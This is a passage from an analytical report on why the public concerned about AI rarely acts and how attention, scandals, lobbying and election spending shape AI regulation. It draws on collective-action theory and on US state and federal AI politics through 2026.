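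People who worry about AI look like such a group. Free riding could explain why those who already rank AI highly don't do anything about it, but it can't explain why so few voters tell pollsters that AI is their top issue, because saying so takes almost no effort.

### Why a few companies find it easier

Suppose the same rule would cost each of five AI companies $10 million. Their combined loss of $50 million is half of what the public would gain. But if spending $1 million on lobbyists would raise the chance of defeating the rule by 20 percentage points, a single company could expect to save $2 million, so it would pay for the lobbyists even if the other four did nothing.

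A second advantage of small groups is that their members have a reason to bargain with each other, as Olson explains in a dictionary entry, *collective action* (2008). Each of two large firms can see what the other does and knows that its own choice affects the other's profits. In a group of a million, one person's refusal to contribute changes nobody else's situation, so no one has a reason to bargain. Small groups still tend to do less than would be best for them, and the member with the most at stake often contributes more than its share, which Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

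Olson thought large groups could organise only if they used compulsion or offered selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person contributes. A law against dangerous AI would protect everyone, whether or not they had campaigned for it, but an organisation can limit an insurance discount to its members. For example, American farm organisations got most of their members by deducting dues from the rebates that farmers received from cooperatives and insurance companies. Doctors' associations offered journals and referrals. Unions had the closed shop, in which only members could have the job. On this view, the lobbying power of such organisations is a by-product of services that people wanted for themselves.

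An AI campaign has less to offer. It can't make membership a condition of employment, and few people need a professional journal on its subject. But it could offer company, which people can get only by taking part. The Sunrise message that did so well in the American climate megastudy promised something like this. Olson thought social rewards of this kind worked mainly in small groups, or in large organisations made up of small groups. If so, a campaign with 200 local branches should get more work out of its members than one with the same number of members on an email list.

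Olson also noticed that people ignore very small amounts of effort or expense, which is why they vote and sign petitions although neither is likely to change the result. He quotes Samuel Johnson's remark that the English of his day would not give twenty shillings to restore the exiled Stuart kings, but would vote for them by twenty to one. Many people who tell pollsters they want AI regulation may similarly be willing to vote for it but not to give money or much effort.

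Olson's theory does not easily explain movements whose members give up a lot for a cause. He suggests leaving such movements to psychologists. He also admits that if a feeling of moral worth counts as a selective incentive, no evidence could refute the theory, because any sacrifice would count as self-interested.

### Waiting for other people

Olson's campaigner ignores what other people do, because it doesn't change her best choice. In reality, people often watch each other when deciding whether to take part. Someone who would be embarrassed to march with ten people might enjoy marching with ten thousand.

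*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) describes what can happen when people wait for others to act. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before that person will. At that point the benefits of joining start to exceed the drawbacks, so the threshold depends on what the person has to lose as well as how much they care.

In a crowd of 100 people who might riot, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before they join. One person has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, so the person with threshold 1 joins. Now two people are rioting, so the person with threshold 2 joins, and this continues until all 100 are rioting.

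If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first person still breaks a window, but everybody else is waiting for at least two people to act, so the riot ends with one rioter. The average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51. A newspaper would probably describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with one troublemaker, though no ordinary opinion poll could distinguish the two.

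If a share r of the crowd has joined at one step, the share at the next step is F(r), the proportion of people whose thresholds are r or lower. The process stops when F(r) = r. Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. About six people out of 100 rioted when the standard deviation was just under 12.2, and nearly all did when it was just over 12.2.

Luck alone can produce large differences between places. Suppose the thresholds for joining a riot in a city are spread evenly from 0 to 99 per cent of the crowd, and crowds of 100 form at random. About 37 per cent of the crowds will contain nobody willing to go first. Another 14 per cent will contain exactly one person willing to go first and nobody willing to go second. So about half the crowds will produce one rioter or none, although they all come from the same population. If one town holds a large protest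 about AI and another holds none, people in the second town may care just as much.

Low participation is weak evidence of low concern. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) describe an extreme case of a group in which everyone would join as soon as one other person did. All of them are very keen, but nobody would ever join because nobody would go first.

But Macy and Evtushenko found that much of the model's fragility disappears if people are slightly unpredictable. They let simulated people occasionally act too early or fail to act when they should, with an average error rate of about 3 per cent. The thresholds had an average of 25 and Granovetter's critical standard deviation of 12.2. Only a quarter of the crowds of 100 reached nearly full participation without errors, but all of them did within about 25 rounds when errors were added. With errors, crowds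 of 1,000 took about ten rounds, while groups of ten remained hard to predict.

A national public is much larger than 1,000 people, so the lack of one person with the right threshold is unlikely to hold it back for long. If millions of people were almost ready to act on AI and could see each other, someone would probably have set them off by accident. Years of inaction would then suggest that most thresholds are high. But people may have high thresholds because they are busy or afraid of looking foolish, so this would not show that they don't care.

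For AI, visibility may matter more than the exact thresholds. The public can't see how many letters have reached a senator's office, so one person's letter can't prompt the next person to write. To start a chain reaction, campaigners need to organise actions that people can watch, such as marches, or publish a running count.

### Opinions that people hide

The economist Timur Kuran added that people often conceal what they want, which he calls preference falsification. Someone who hates the government may praise it in public because she could lose her job or her freedom by being honest. Those who find lying most uncomfortable speak out first, and as more people join them, the risk to each falls. A government can therefore look secure until a few weeks before it falls, and afterwards people say they had always opposed it. Macy and Evtushenko mention this as one of the explanations scholars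 have offered for the revolution in Iran and the collapse of the Soviet Union, both of which surprised most observers.

The theory explains such surprises better than it predicts them. Hidden opinions are hard to measure, so observers can rarely rule out that a quiet population might be about to revolt.

The idea that people hide their preferences doesn't fit the general public's view of AI very well, at least in democracies. Most Americans readily tell pollsters that they are worried, and they can do so without risking arrest. Hidden preferences are more plausible among people with something to lose, such as an engineer at an AI company, or a legislator who takes extinction seriously but fears ridicule. When senators from both parties suddenly began to talk about the dangers in September 2026, some of them may have been saying what they had privately thought for a while, or they may have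 formed their opinions only after seeing how much attention the issue was getting.

### Guessing how many others would act

Even when nobody hides their views, people can be wrong about how many others agree with them. The best-known evidence is on climate change. *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (Andre and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of almost 130,000 people in 125 countries. Respondents said whether they would give 1 per cent of their household income every month to fight global warming, and estimated how many out of 100 others in their country would.

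Worldwide, 69 per cent of respondents said they would contribute, but on average they guessed that 43 per cent of their compatriots would. The average guess was too low in all 125 countries. In the United States, 48 per cent were willing to contribute and the average guess was 33 per cent. Only 16 per cent of Americans thought that at least half of their compatriots would contribute.

This could matter because people tend to contribute when they think others will. People whose estimate of the share of others willing to contribute was one percentage point higher were about 0.46 percentage points more likely to be willing themselves. If the higher estimate caused the greater willingness, closing the 26-point gap would raise willingness by about 12 points. But people may base their estimates on their own willingness, in which case correcting those estimates would do much less.

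*Correcting climate ‘misperceptions’ may not boost climate action* (Milligan, 2026) describes five surveys of more than 5,000 people in Germany and the United States by Kevin Tiede and colleagues. In one, 37 per cent of participants said they would give 1 per cent of their household income to the conservation charity WWF, but only 4 per cent of participants donated when they got the chance. Participants guessed that 34 per cent of the others would say yes, which was nearly right, and that 23 per cent would donate, which was almost six times the actual share.

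People can underestimate how many others support a cause and overestimate how many do anything for it. Tiede and colleagues found the same pattern for various policies and habits. Participants guessed too low when the true figure was high and too high when it was low, which suggests that they were uncertain and guessed near the middle.

A pull towards 50 per cent can't fully explain the climate gap, however. *Can homophily explain public underestimation of climate policy support?* (Landgren, Nagpal and colleagues, 2026) discusses an American survey in which 67 per cent of people supported a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, while the average guess at that support was 37 per cent. A pull towards 50 would lower a guess from 67, but not below 50. The worldwide guess of 43 per cent is also below 50, so something else must make people pessimistic.

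Landgren and colleagues used mathematical models to test whether people underestimate support for climate policy because they mostly know others who think as they do. This would explain why opponents underestimate support, but it should make supporters overestimate it, and they underestimate it too. Friendships alone would produce the real pattern only if supporters associated disproportionately with opponents, which seems unlikely. News coverage that favoured critics of climate policy would also explain the pattern, but the evidence that coverage is biased in this way is mixed.

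Correcting the error, whatever its cause, may not get people to act. In two of the surveys Milligan describes, participants who learned that 68 per cent of people were willing to contribute became more willing to say they would donate, but the information had no clear effect on what they gave. Tiede warns that people might have given more with longer to decide and a choice of charity. The result still counts against the cheap and popular remedy of telling people that they are in the majority.

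Officials also underestimate public support for climate action. *United Nations Environment Assembly attendees underestimate public willingness to contribute* (Fang, Ettinger and Innocenti, 2025) surveyed 191 people at the 2024 assembly. *Policymakers underestimate public support for climate action* (Oxford Smith School, 2025) reports that the policymakers surveyed guessed that 37 per cent of people worldwide would contribute to climate action, when 69 per cent had said they would. *Public support for climate action is underestimated in the German political domain* (Sevincer, Hostlowsky and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar error among 1,599 German politicians.

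There seems to be no comparable survey about AI. If people guess about AI as they do about climate change, they will underestimate how many Americans worry about human survival and greatly overestimate how many have signed a petition. The gap between what people said they would do and what they did was about as wide in the petition experiment by Battiston and colleagues as in the donation survey. A campaign could truthfully publicise how many people say they would sign or how many do, but the second figure might discourage people.

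### How groups overcome the problem

Far more people volunteer than would if Olson were completely right. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom notes that his claim became known as the "zero contribution thesis". Much of her work, which won her a Nobel prize in economics in 2009, provides evidence against it.

Ostrom studied people who share a resource they could easily ruin, such as a fishery, forest or irrigation system. Each user gains by taking a little more, so Olson's logic suggests that they will destroy it unless a government or private owner steps in. Ostrom reports in *Beyond Markets and States* that isolated, anonymous participants in laboratory games did take too much, but took less once they could talk to each other, although nothing forced them to keep their word. Her large studies of irrigation in Nepal and forests around the world also gave reason to doubt that governments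 always manage such resources better than the people who use them.

Mongabay's *Can Elinor Ostrom’s revolutionary ideas halt climate change* (2014) says Ostrom found eight "design principles" in shared resources that had lasted. *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources* lists them. It should be clear who may use the resource, and people should take in proportion to what they put in. Most of those affected should have a say in the rules, and somebody should check that people follow them. The other principles are penalties that start small, cheap ways to settle disputes, official recognition of the group's right to organise, and, for large systems, small groups within larger ones.

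People who worry about AI meet hardly any of these conditions. They have no clear membership, and nobody checks who wrote a letter or penalises those who didn't. Ostrom's fishermen could also exclude a cheat from the fishery, but nobody can exclude a free rider from the benefits of a safety law. A town that opposes a data centre comes closer to meeting the conditions, because its residents know each other and can see who attended the hearing. AI companies also come closer, because there are few enough of them to watch one another.

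The sociologists Pamela Oliver and Gerald Marwell challenge Olson on group size with their critical-mass theory. *Paradox of group size* points out that larger groups have more resources and more people who might contribute. Suppose a campaign for an AI law costs $2 million, however many people the law would benefit, and one person in a thousand cares enough to give $2,000. A town of 10,000 people would raise only $20,000, but a country of a million would raise the full $2 million, even with the other 999,000 people free riding.

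A committed few can also make it easier for others to join. The first volunteers rent a hall, write a model letter and find out which committee matters, so the next person needs only twenty minutes to help. But if the first contributions achieve most of what is possible, later ones add little and people may leave the rest to the enthusiasts. Critical-mass theory therefore predicts that early work will set off wider participation only when it makes later work more worthwhile. That condition plausibly holds for a law that needs 100,000 letters to pass, since the first 60,000 achieve nothing without the rest.

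How organisers treat their first recruits may also matter. In *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014), the political scientist Hahrie Han compared local chapters of two American associations, one focused on health and one on the environment. The less active chapters tended either to rely on a few people who did everything or to ask as many people as possible for something quick. The most active chapters also asked for quick help, but they trained volunteers, gave them responsibility and built relationships between them. Han did not assign these methods at random, so training may have been easier in places where people were already active. Still, her findings suggest that an organisation can create some of the commitment that Olson and Granovetter took as given.

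### What the theories predict about AI

These theories imply different ways to get the worried public to do more, and researchers have tested hardly any of them in the case of AI.

| Theory | Prediction about worried people who do nothing | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|
| Free riding | They will act only if acting is nearly free or they get something for themselves | Laboratory games, where many people give more than Olson's theory allows |
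| Thresholds | They will join once they see enough others act | Mainly simulations |
| Hidden preferences | They say less in public than they believe, and will speak out suddenly | Past revolutions, after the event |
| Misperception | They will act once they learn how many others are willing | Climate surveys, where donations showed no clear rise |
| Ostrom's conditions | They will do more in small groups whose members talk and can see who helps | Laboratory games and field studies of shared resources |
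| Critical mass | They will follow if a committed few pay the early costs | No direct test on AI |

The petition experiment by Battiston and colleagues is the closest thing to a test on AI, but it doesn't show which theory is right. Olson would expect many people to say they would sign and few to make the effort. Granovetter would also expect few signatures if most people were waiting for a longer list, and so would anyone who thinks that most of the people who said yes never really cared.

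A small change to that experiment would help separate people who are waiting for others to join from those who are free riding. The researchers could tell some people truthfully about a petition with 30 signatures and others about a similar one with 30,000, instead of adding the same few fake signatures to every petition. If people are waiting for others to join, more of them should sign the longer petition. If they are free riding, the longer list should make no difference or even put them off, since their signatures seem unnecessary.

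## How public attention changes what governments do

Even a well-organised public can't change policy unless politicians respond. In *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, the political scientist Pepper Culpepper (2010) argues that their response depends on how many voters are paying attention: "business power goes down as political salience goes up". He thinks organised business tends to prevail on issues few voters follow, and calls policymaking on these issues "quiet politics".

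Suppose a legislator has to decide how AI companies must test their models, and hardly any of her voters will hear about it. She doesn't know what a good test looks like, so she asks people who do, many of whom work for the companies. If she passes the question to an expert committee, some of the same people will sit on it. Reporters also rely on the companies to explain the subject. She loses no votes by siding with the companies and would make enemies for no reward by opposing them, so nobody has to bribe her to take their side.

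If voters start to follow AI risk, a politician's opponent can attack her for siding with AI companies. The companies still know more than she does, but she now needs a position she can defend in public. This can happen without voters changing their minds, because they may have wanted strict rules all along and only now begun to vote based on the issue.

Culpepper's main evidence concerns hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. His book compares France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Takeover rules affect who controls a country's biggest firms, but voters rarely noticed them, and in his account managers mostly got the rules they wanted whichever party governed. Managers found it harder to control executive pay, which is easier to understand and makes people angry. Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, adds that Swiss business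 lost national votes on both pay and immigration even when it was united.

A few countries can't rule out other explanations. Reporters like a fight, so an issue may become salient because business is already losing.

Culpepper has also qualified the theory. Companies lose one of their main advantages, expertise, when populist politicians despise experts. Business is often divided, as it was over Brexit, and large technology firms increasingly lobby for themselves rather than through associations. Unions can use quiet politics too, as powerful unions do in Denmark. Business can also win when the public is paying attention. Swiss business associations helped to defeat an inheritance tax by telling voters that it would put small firms out of business. If people get their news from entirely different outlets, they may never pay attention to the same thing at once.

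Several of these qualifications apply to AI. AI companies disagree about regulation, and a small safety organisation with technical staff can advise a legislator quietly, much as companies do.

### Scandals and other focusing events

A scandal, accident or crisis that suddenly draws public attention to an issue is called a focusing event. The political scientist Thomas Birkland used a strict definition, in which the harm falls on a particular place or group and the public learns of it at the same time as policymakers. *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream* (Culpepper, Lee and Shandler, 2026) drops both conditions to include financial crises and pandemics. This broader definition suits AI better because a company will often know about a dangerous failure before anyone else.

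Culpepper gives a historical example in *Populism Is Democracy’s Way of the People Telling Elites to ‘Listen Harder’*, an interview with Gultasli. American legislators proposed about 200 food-hygiene laws between 1880 and 1900, and all of them failed. In 1906 Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle*, a novel about the filthy meatpacking industry, and federal regulation soon followed.

Culpepper and his co-author Taeku Lee discuss more recent cases with Grossmann (2026) in *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?* In 2010, Senator Carl Levin's investigators found Goldman Sachs emails in which staff used the phrase "shitty deal" for an investment the bank had sold to its clients. Republicans had been blocking the Dodd–Frank financial reforms. They still disliked the bill, Culpepper says, but did not want to defend Goldman Sachs on television, and their resistance collapsed within days.

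In California, property developer Alastair Mactaggart was already collecting signatures for a referendum on privacy when the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke in 2018. The consultancy had obtained the data of up to 87 million Facebook users. State legislators expected Mactaggart to win and wanted a privacy law they could amend later, so they passed one themselves.

Timing mattered as well. In 2013, lobbyists were filling the European Union's draft privacy regulation, the GDPR, with loopholes when Edward Snowden revealed how American and British intelligence agencies used technology companies' data. European politicians toughened the bill they were already considering. The Obama administration had no bill ready, and one of its own agencies was doing the spying. By the time it proposed a bill, officials were trying to repair relations with the technology companies, and the bill failed.

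In each successful case, somebody had a proposal ready or pushed one through. Some scandals led to little change. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, left-leaning media blamed weak regulation and right-leaning media blamed a crook who gave money to Democrats. Evidence that Exxon's own scientists had predicted global warming made Europeans and American Democrats, but not Republicans, want more climate regulation.

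Scandals that preceded a law are easy to pick out, but Lee concedes that if researchers pooled every scandal, the average effect on policy "might not be that big".

### The four-country experiment

Culpepper and colleagues tested the first part of the process, the effect of news coverage on voters. In March 2023, YouGov surveyed people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States about their politics and their views on technology. Ten days later it invited them back, and 3,986 people completed both surveys. Some read an article about Cambridge Analytica, modelled on real press coverage, while the others read a neutral article about a retailer, such as Office Depot.

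Afterwards, everyone answered four questions about regulating technology companies. Two of the questions mentioned a drawback of regulation, such as fewer inventions like the iPhone. People also said how important the issue was to them and how likely they were, in the next year, to protest, sign a petition, contact a representative or look for more information. All the answers were on five-point scales.

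| Outcome | Effect of reading about the scandal |
|---|---|
| Support for regulation | Higher in all four countries, from 0.10 points in Britain to 0.32 in the United States |
| Personal importance of the issue | Up 0.44 points overall, and 0.55 in France and the United States |
| Intention to take part | Higher overall, in Germany and in the United States, but no clear change in France or Britain |
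| Anger | Up 1.58 points overall |

The article worked about equally well on the left and the right. Between the two surveys, strong support for regulation rose from 36 to 50 per cent among centrists and conservatives who read it, and from 53 to 63 per cent among progressives who did. These figures cover only people who read the article, so some of the rise might have happened without it.

Salience changed more than opinion did, as the theory of quiet politics requires. Culpepper and colleagues conclude that anger caused most of the changes, but they didn't assign anger at random, so this conclusion is less certain than the effect of the article. The article also mentioned that Facebook had escaped legal liability, which may have annoyed people as much as the original scandal.

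They also suggest that scandals engage people who had stopped paying attention to politics. Readers who came to see the issue as more important between the surveys had started with little intention of taking part and little belief that they could influence big business. If so, scandals might help reach people like Daniel, the imaginary fatalist. But the researchers picked out this group by its change in score, and people who give unusually low answers in one survey often give higher ones in the next, whatever they have read.

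Culpepper and colleagues report no later survey, so nobody knows how long the effects lasted. In the AI experiment by Battiston and co-authors, the effects on policy preferences had disappeared after two months, and a bill can easily take longer than that. Reading one article at a pollster's request also differs from living through a scandal, when the story may run for weeks and companies put out their own version.

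### Whether opinion moves policy at all

Even lasting public anger might not change the law. The best-known evidence is Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a policy change, and checked whether the government made the change within four years. They compared the influence of people with middle incomes, people with incomes near the top 10 per cent, and interest groups.

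Gilens and Page found that the government adopted a change about 18 per cent of the time when one in five affluent people supported it, and about 45 per cent of the time when four in five did. Interest groups also had a substantial effect. Once Gilens and Page accounted for the influence of affluent people and interest groups, the views of people with middle incomes had almost no effect.

But people with middle and high incomes mostly want the same things. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90 per cent of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53 per cent of the time and the middle 47 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. This makes it hard to separate the two groups' influence statistically.

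Counting majorities this way also has a weakness, since it treats the two groups as agreeing on a policy that 90 per cent of the affluent and 55 per cent of people with middle incomes support. And if governments listen only to the affluent, people with middle incomes get what they want by luck and could lose it whenever the two groups disagree.

We can learn little about AI from either side's result. The affluent people in Gilens and Page's study have incomes closer to a dentist's than to a technology founder's. Gilens and Page also took their questions from opinion polls, which seldom cover obscure rules, so their data leave out much of what Culpepper calls quiet politics.

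In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Lax and Phillips estimated support for 39 policies in each American state and found that state policy matched the majority's view only about half the time. The match was better on more salient issues, which fits Culpepper's theory, although even a large majority on a salient issue could lose.

Politicians can also change what the public thinks. In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), Gabriel Lenz used surveys of the same people taken before and after an issue became prominent. He found that voters seldom switched to a politician who shared their view and more often adopted the view of the politician they already supported. Broockman and Butler (2017) tested this in a field experiment in which American state legislators sent constituents letters about their positions on various issues. Recipients tended to move towards the legislator's position, even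 when the letter gave little reason for it.

Voters may be especially open to this on AI, because half of them told Pew they agreed with neither party on it. That may not last. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) describes a scorecard on which congressional Republicans averaged 3.64 out of 5 for enthusiasm about data centres and Democrats averaged 1.97. If the parties divide over AI safety too, polls may start to reflect what politicians have told their supporters to think. In that case, a change in opinion before a new law would no longer show that the public caused the law.

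### The vote to keep state AI laws

The American fight over state AI laws began with little public attention. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a large tax and spending bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI rules. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

Opinion on the ban was more divided than the vote suggests. Two days earlier, Ted Cruz, who led the push for the ban, had agreed on a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a fellow Republican from Tennessee who wanted to protect children and musicians. Blackburn then backed out. Once the ban was clearly going to fail, its supporters had little reason to vote for it, and even Cruz voted to remove it.

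State officials probably did the most to defeat the ban. Forty attorneys general had written to Congress against it, as had 17 Republican governors and about 260 state legislators. The ban would have taken away their own powers, so they had reason to oppose it without public attention. Child-safety groups and the music industry also helped. No scandal forced the vote, and few voters were probably following one provision in a bill about taxes and health care.

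Public opinion may still have mattered indirectly. Senators could easily imagine an opponent's advertisement accusing them of shielding technology companies from child-safety laws, and they may have acted to avoid that criticism before the issue had drawn voters' attention.

Supporters of pre-emption, which means using federal law to override state law, tried again but failed to get it into the annual defence bill in December 2025. President Trump then signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband money from some states. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, but the president could issue it without Congress's approval.

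In June 2026, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a milder version in the House. It would override state laws on AI development for three years (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026) and write existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). A safety group still objected that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI" (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*).

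The proposed override had shrunk from ten years to three, and its supporters were offering federal rules in exchange. Opponents had won these concessions without passing a law, though mainly through organised resistance by the states.

### California and New York

California's first bill to regulate the most powerful AI models, SB 1047, attracted far more attention than its second. Hollywood actors, famous computer scientists and members of Congress took sides, and polls suggested that most Californians supported the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice.

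Exactly a year later, Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 53, that drew on their report. It requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise safety concerns. Unlike SB 1047, it doesn't require companies to build in the ability to shut down their models. Anthropic endorsed SB 53.

The quieter campaign succeeded after the louder one failed, which seems to count against the idea that public attention defeats business. But the louder campaign may have made the quieter one possible, since a governor who has vetoed a popular bill has some reason to sign a replacement. The details of the compromise fit the quiet politics explanation better, because academics and companies shaped it, and companies can accept a duty to publish plans.

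New York's legislature passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after its sponsors had agreed to bring it much closer to California's, and despite Trump's executive order against state AI laws shortly before. A few determined legislators were mainly responsible for both states' laws, helped by safety groups and divisions within the industry. Broad public support made their job easier, but there is little sign that either governor feared losing an election over AI.

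### What the election money bought

The AI industry then tried to make legislators fear it. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the industry's political groups as trying to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who push for such rules. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that AI super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates, spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats.

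Two networks dominated, each supporting candidates from both parties. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national standard. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Public First, which has substantial backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

| Race | Spending | Result |
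|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future over $8.1m against Alex Bores; Public First about $15m for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8m for Darline Graham (R) from Leading the Future's side | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Flint lost |
| Florida 25th District | Leading the Future $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D); Public First $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
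| Nebraska, Senate | Public First $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |

The defeat of Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, did not give the industry a friendlier candidate. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, notes that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores also had far more money behind him than Leading the Future spent against him, so its spending may not explain his loss. He thought the spending had mostly helped to "elevate the issue of AI".

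The networks became more cautious after that. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, says they changed tactics when they faced a backlash from both parties. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis, reports that AI super PACs had put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general-election races. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews attacked her opponent, Graham, over the money, calling her "Data Center Darline", and won by about four points.

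In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) credits anger about data centres with helping Democrats win control of Congress. Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

None of this proves that voters turned against candidates because of AI. Democrats did well across the country, and Republicans supported by the safety network, including Singer, lost too. *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'* (Gioino, 2026) describes how rich donors lost widely in races that had nothing to do with AI.

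Counts of wins are also easy to manipulate. The cryptocurrency industry's main network, Fairshake, boasted that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. An earlier article, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), counted the crypto and AI industries' results together and found that their side had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called.

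The effect on other legislators is harder to see. A state senator who watched an industry group spend $8.1 million against Bores might drop an AI bill without explaining why. White argues that much of the crypto groups' power in Congress came from legislators' fear of them, and that the losses have reduced it. The same may be true for AI, but this will only become clear from which bills legislators introduce now.

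### Congress and Trump in the autumn of 2026

The warnings in September 2026 gave Culpepper's theory a more direct test, because attention to AI rose suddenly. Before then, congressional offices had little reason to fear voters over AI. Senior congressional staff judged their voters' priorities about right in a survey that Punchbowl News published, in which 6 per cent expected AI or data centres to be among voters' top three issues in the midterms and 93 per cent expected living costs to be.

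*Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found that more lawmakers were willing to regulate after the warnings. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reports that some House Democrats wanted to delay the recess until Congress had passed safeguards. Bullis (2026) counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*.

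But News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) expected at most a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs before the election. By 30 October, Congress had passed no general AI law, according to Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*. (It had passed a narrow one in 2025 against intimate images shared without consent, including deepfakes.)

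Seven weeks is a short time to judge by. The European Commission proposed the GDPR in 2012, and it became law in 2016. Still, the autumn shows that public attention and many bills aren't enough to produce a law. The Republican leaders who controlled the timetable did not have to choose between supporting a popular bill and embarrassing themselves by voting against it, as they had with Dodd–Frank.

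President Trump's statements about AI risk changed more than the law did. On 14 September, he called the idea that AI might destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). At the end of the month, he held a summit with AI leaders, including some from Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI. On 4 October, he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). In early November, he said he didn't mind guardrails if they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026).

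The warnings are the most obvious cause, because the shift began within weeks of them. But they reached Trump at the same time through the news, polls before an election, and perhaps advisers and company executives. The choice of an intelligence chief to lead the task force suggests that he saw AI at least partly as a security problem, which officials can raise in private without public pressure.

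On 19 November, after his party lost Congress, Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). One might expect bigger concessions if he had mainly been responding to voters. Public attention may therefore have changed how he talked about AI without changing his policy much.

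The new Congress could change that. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, says its members want to regulate AI but that any bill will have to survive a presidential veto. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers, so a bill would need many Republican votes. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the election could still bring a federal standard, although it won't end the mixture of state laws.

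### Rules nobody demanded, and attention that went wrong

Governments sometimes regulate technology before the public asks them to. The European Commission appointed an expert group on AI in 2018 and proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT appeared. China adopted its rules on deepfakes and similar content a few days before ChatGPT's release. The GDPR existed as a draft before Snowden's disclosures angered the public. In all these cases, public apathy did not prevent officials from doing the early work.

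Public attention still affected the content of the European laws. Snowden's revelations helped toughen the GDPR, and legislators added rules for general-purpose models to the AI Act after ChatGPT made such models famous. A government with capable officials may therefore need public attention more to stop companies from weakening the rules than to start regulating.

Public attention can also produce a bad law. In 1987, a newspaper published a list of videos rented by the family of Robert Bork, a Supreme Court nominee. Congress responded to the publicized problem, which was also the one most likely to embarrass legislators, by passing the Video Privacy Protection Act. The act protected Americans' video rental records but not most of the other records that companies kept about them.

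After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 with little debate and only three votes against it across both chambers. The law professor Roberta Romano argued in 2005 that the research then available gave little support to several of its main rules for companies, though other scholars defend the law. An AI accident could lead Congress to act with similar haste, and a legislator who had opposed every earlier bill might vote for whichever one was ready.

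Governments can also weaken good laws once the public stops paying attention. Culpepper told Gultasli that scandals temporarily interrupt business dominance. In 2018, Congress exempted more banks from parts of Dodd–Frank. One of them, Silicon Valley Bank, failed in 2023.

Mactaggart's campaign prompted California to pass a privacy law. When companies began to undermine it, he wrote a second measure that could be amended only to strengthen its protections. About 56 per cent of voters approved it in 2020. The companies then turned to other states. Culpepper says that in Virginia, Amazon wrote a much weaker privacy bill and gave it to a legislator, who introduced it and got it passed.

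## What unions have done to the introduction of machines and AI

Voters have to go through a legislature to change how a technology is used, but workers can sometimes do it directly. An employer who buys a machine needs people to install it, run it or work beside it. If they refuse, production may stop, and the employer then loses money every day, whether or not the public is paying attention. Dockworkers are unusually powerful because thousands of other businesses depend on each port.

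Workers have used this power to delay machines, make employers pay for introducing them, and change how employers use them, but they have rarely kept a useful machine out permanently.

### Delay

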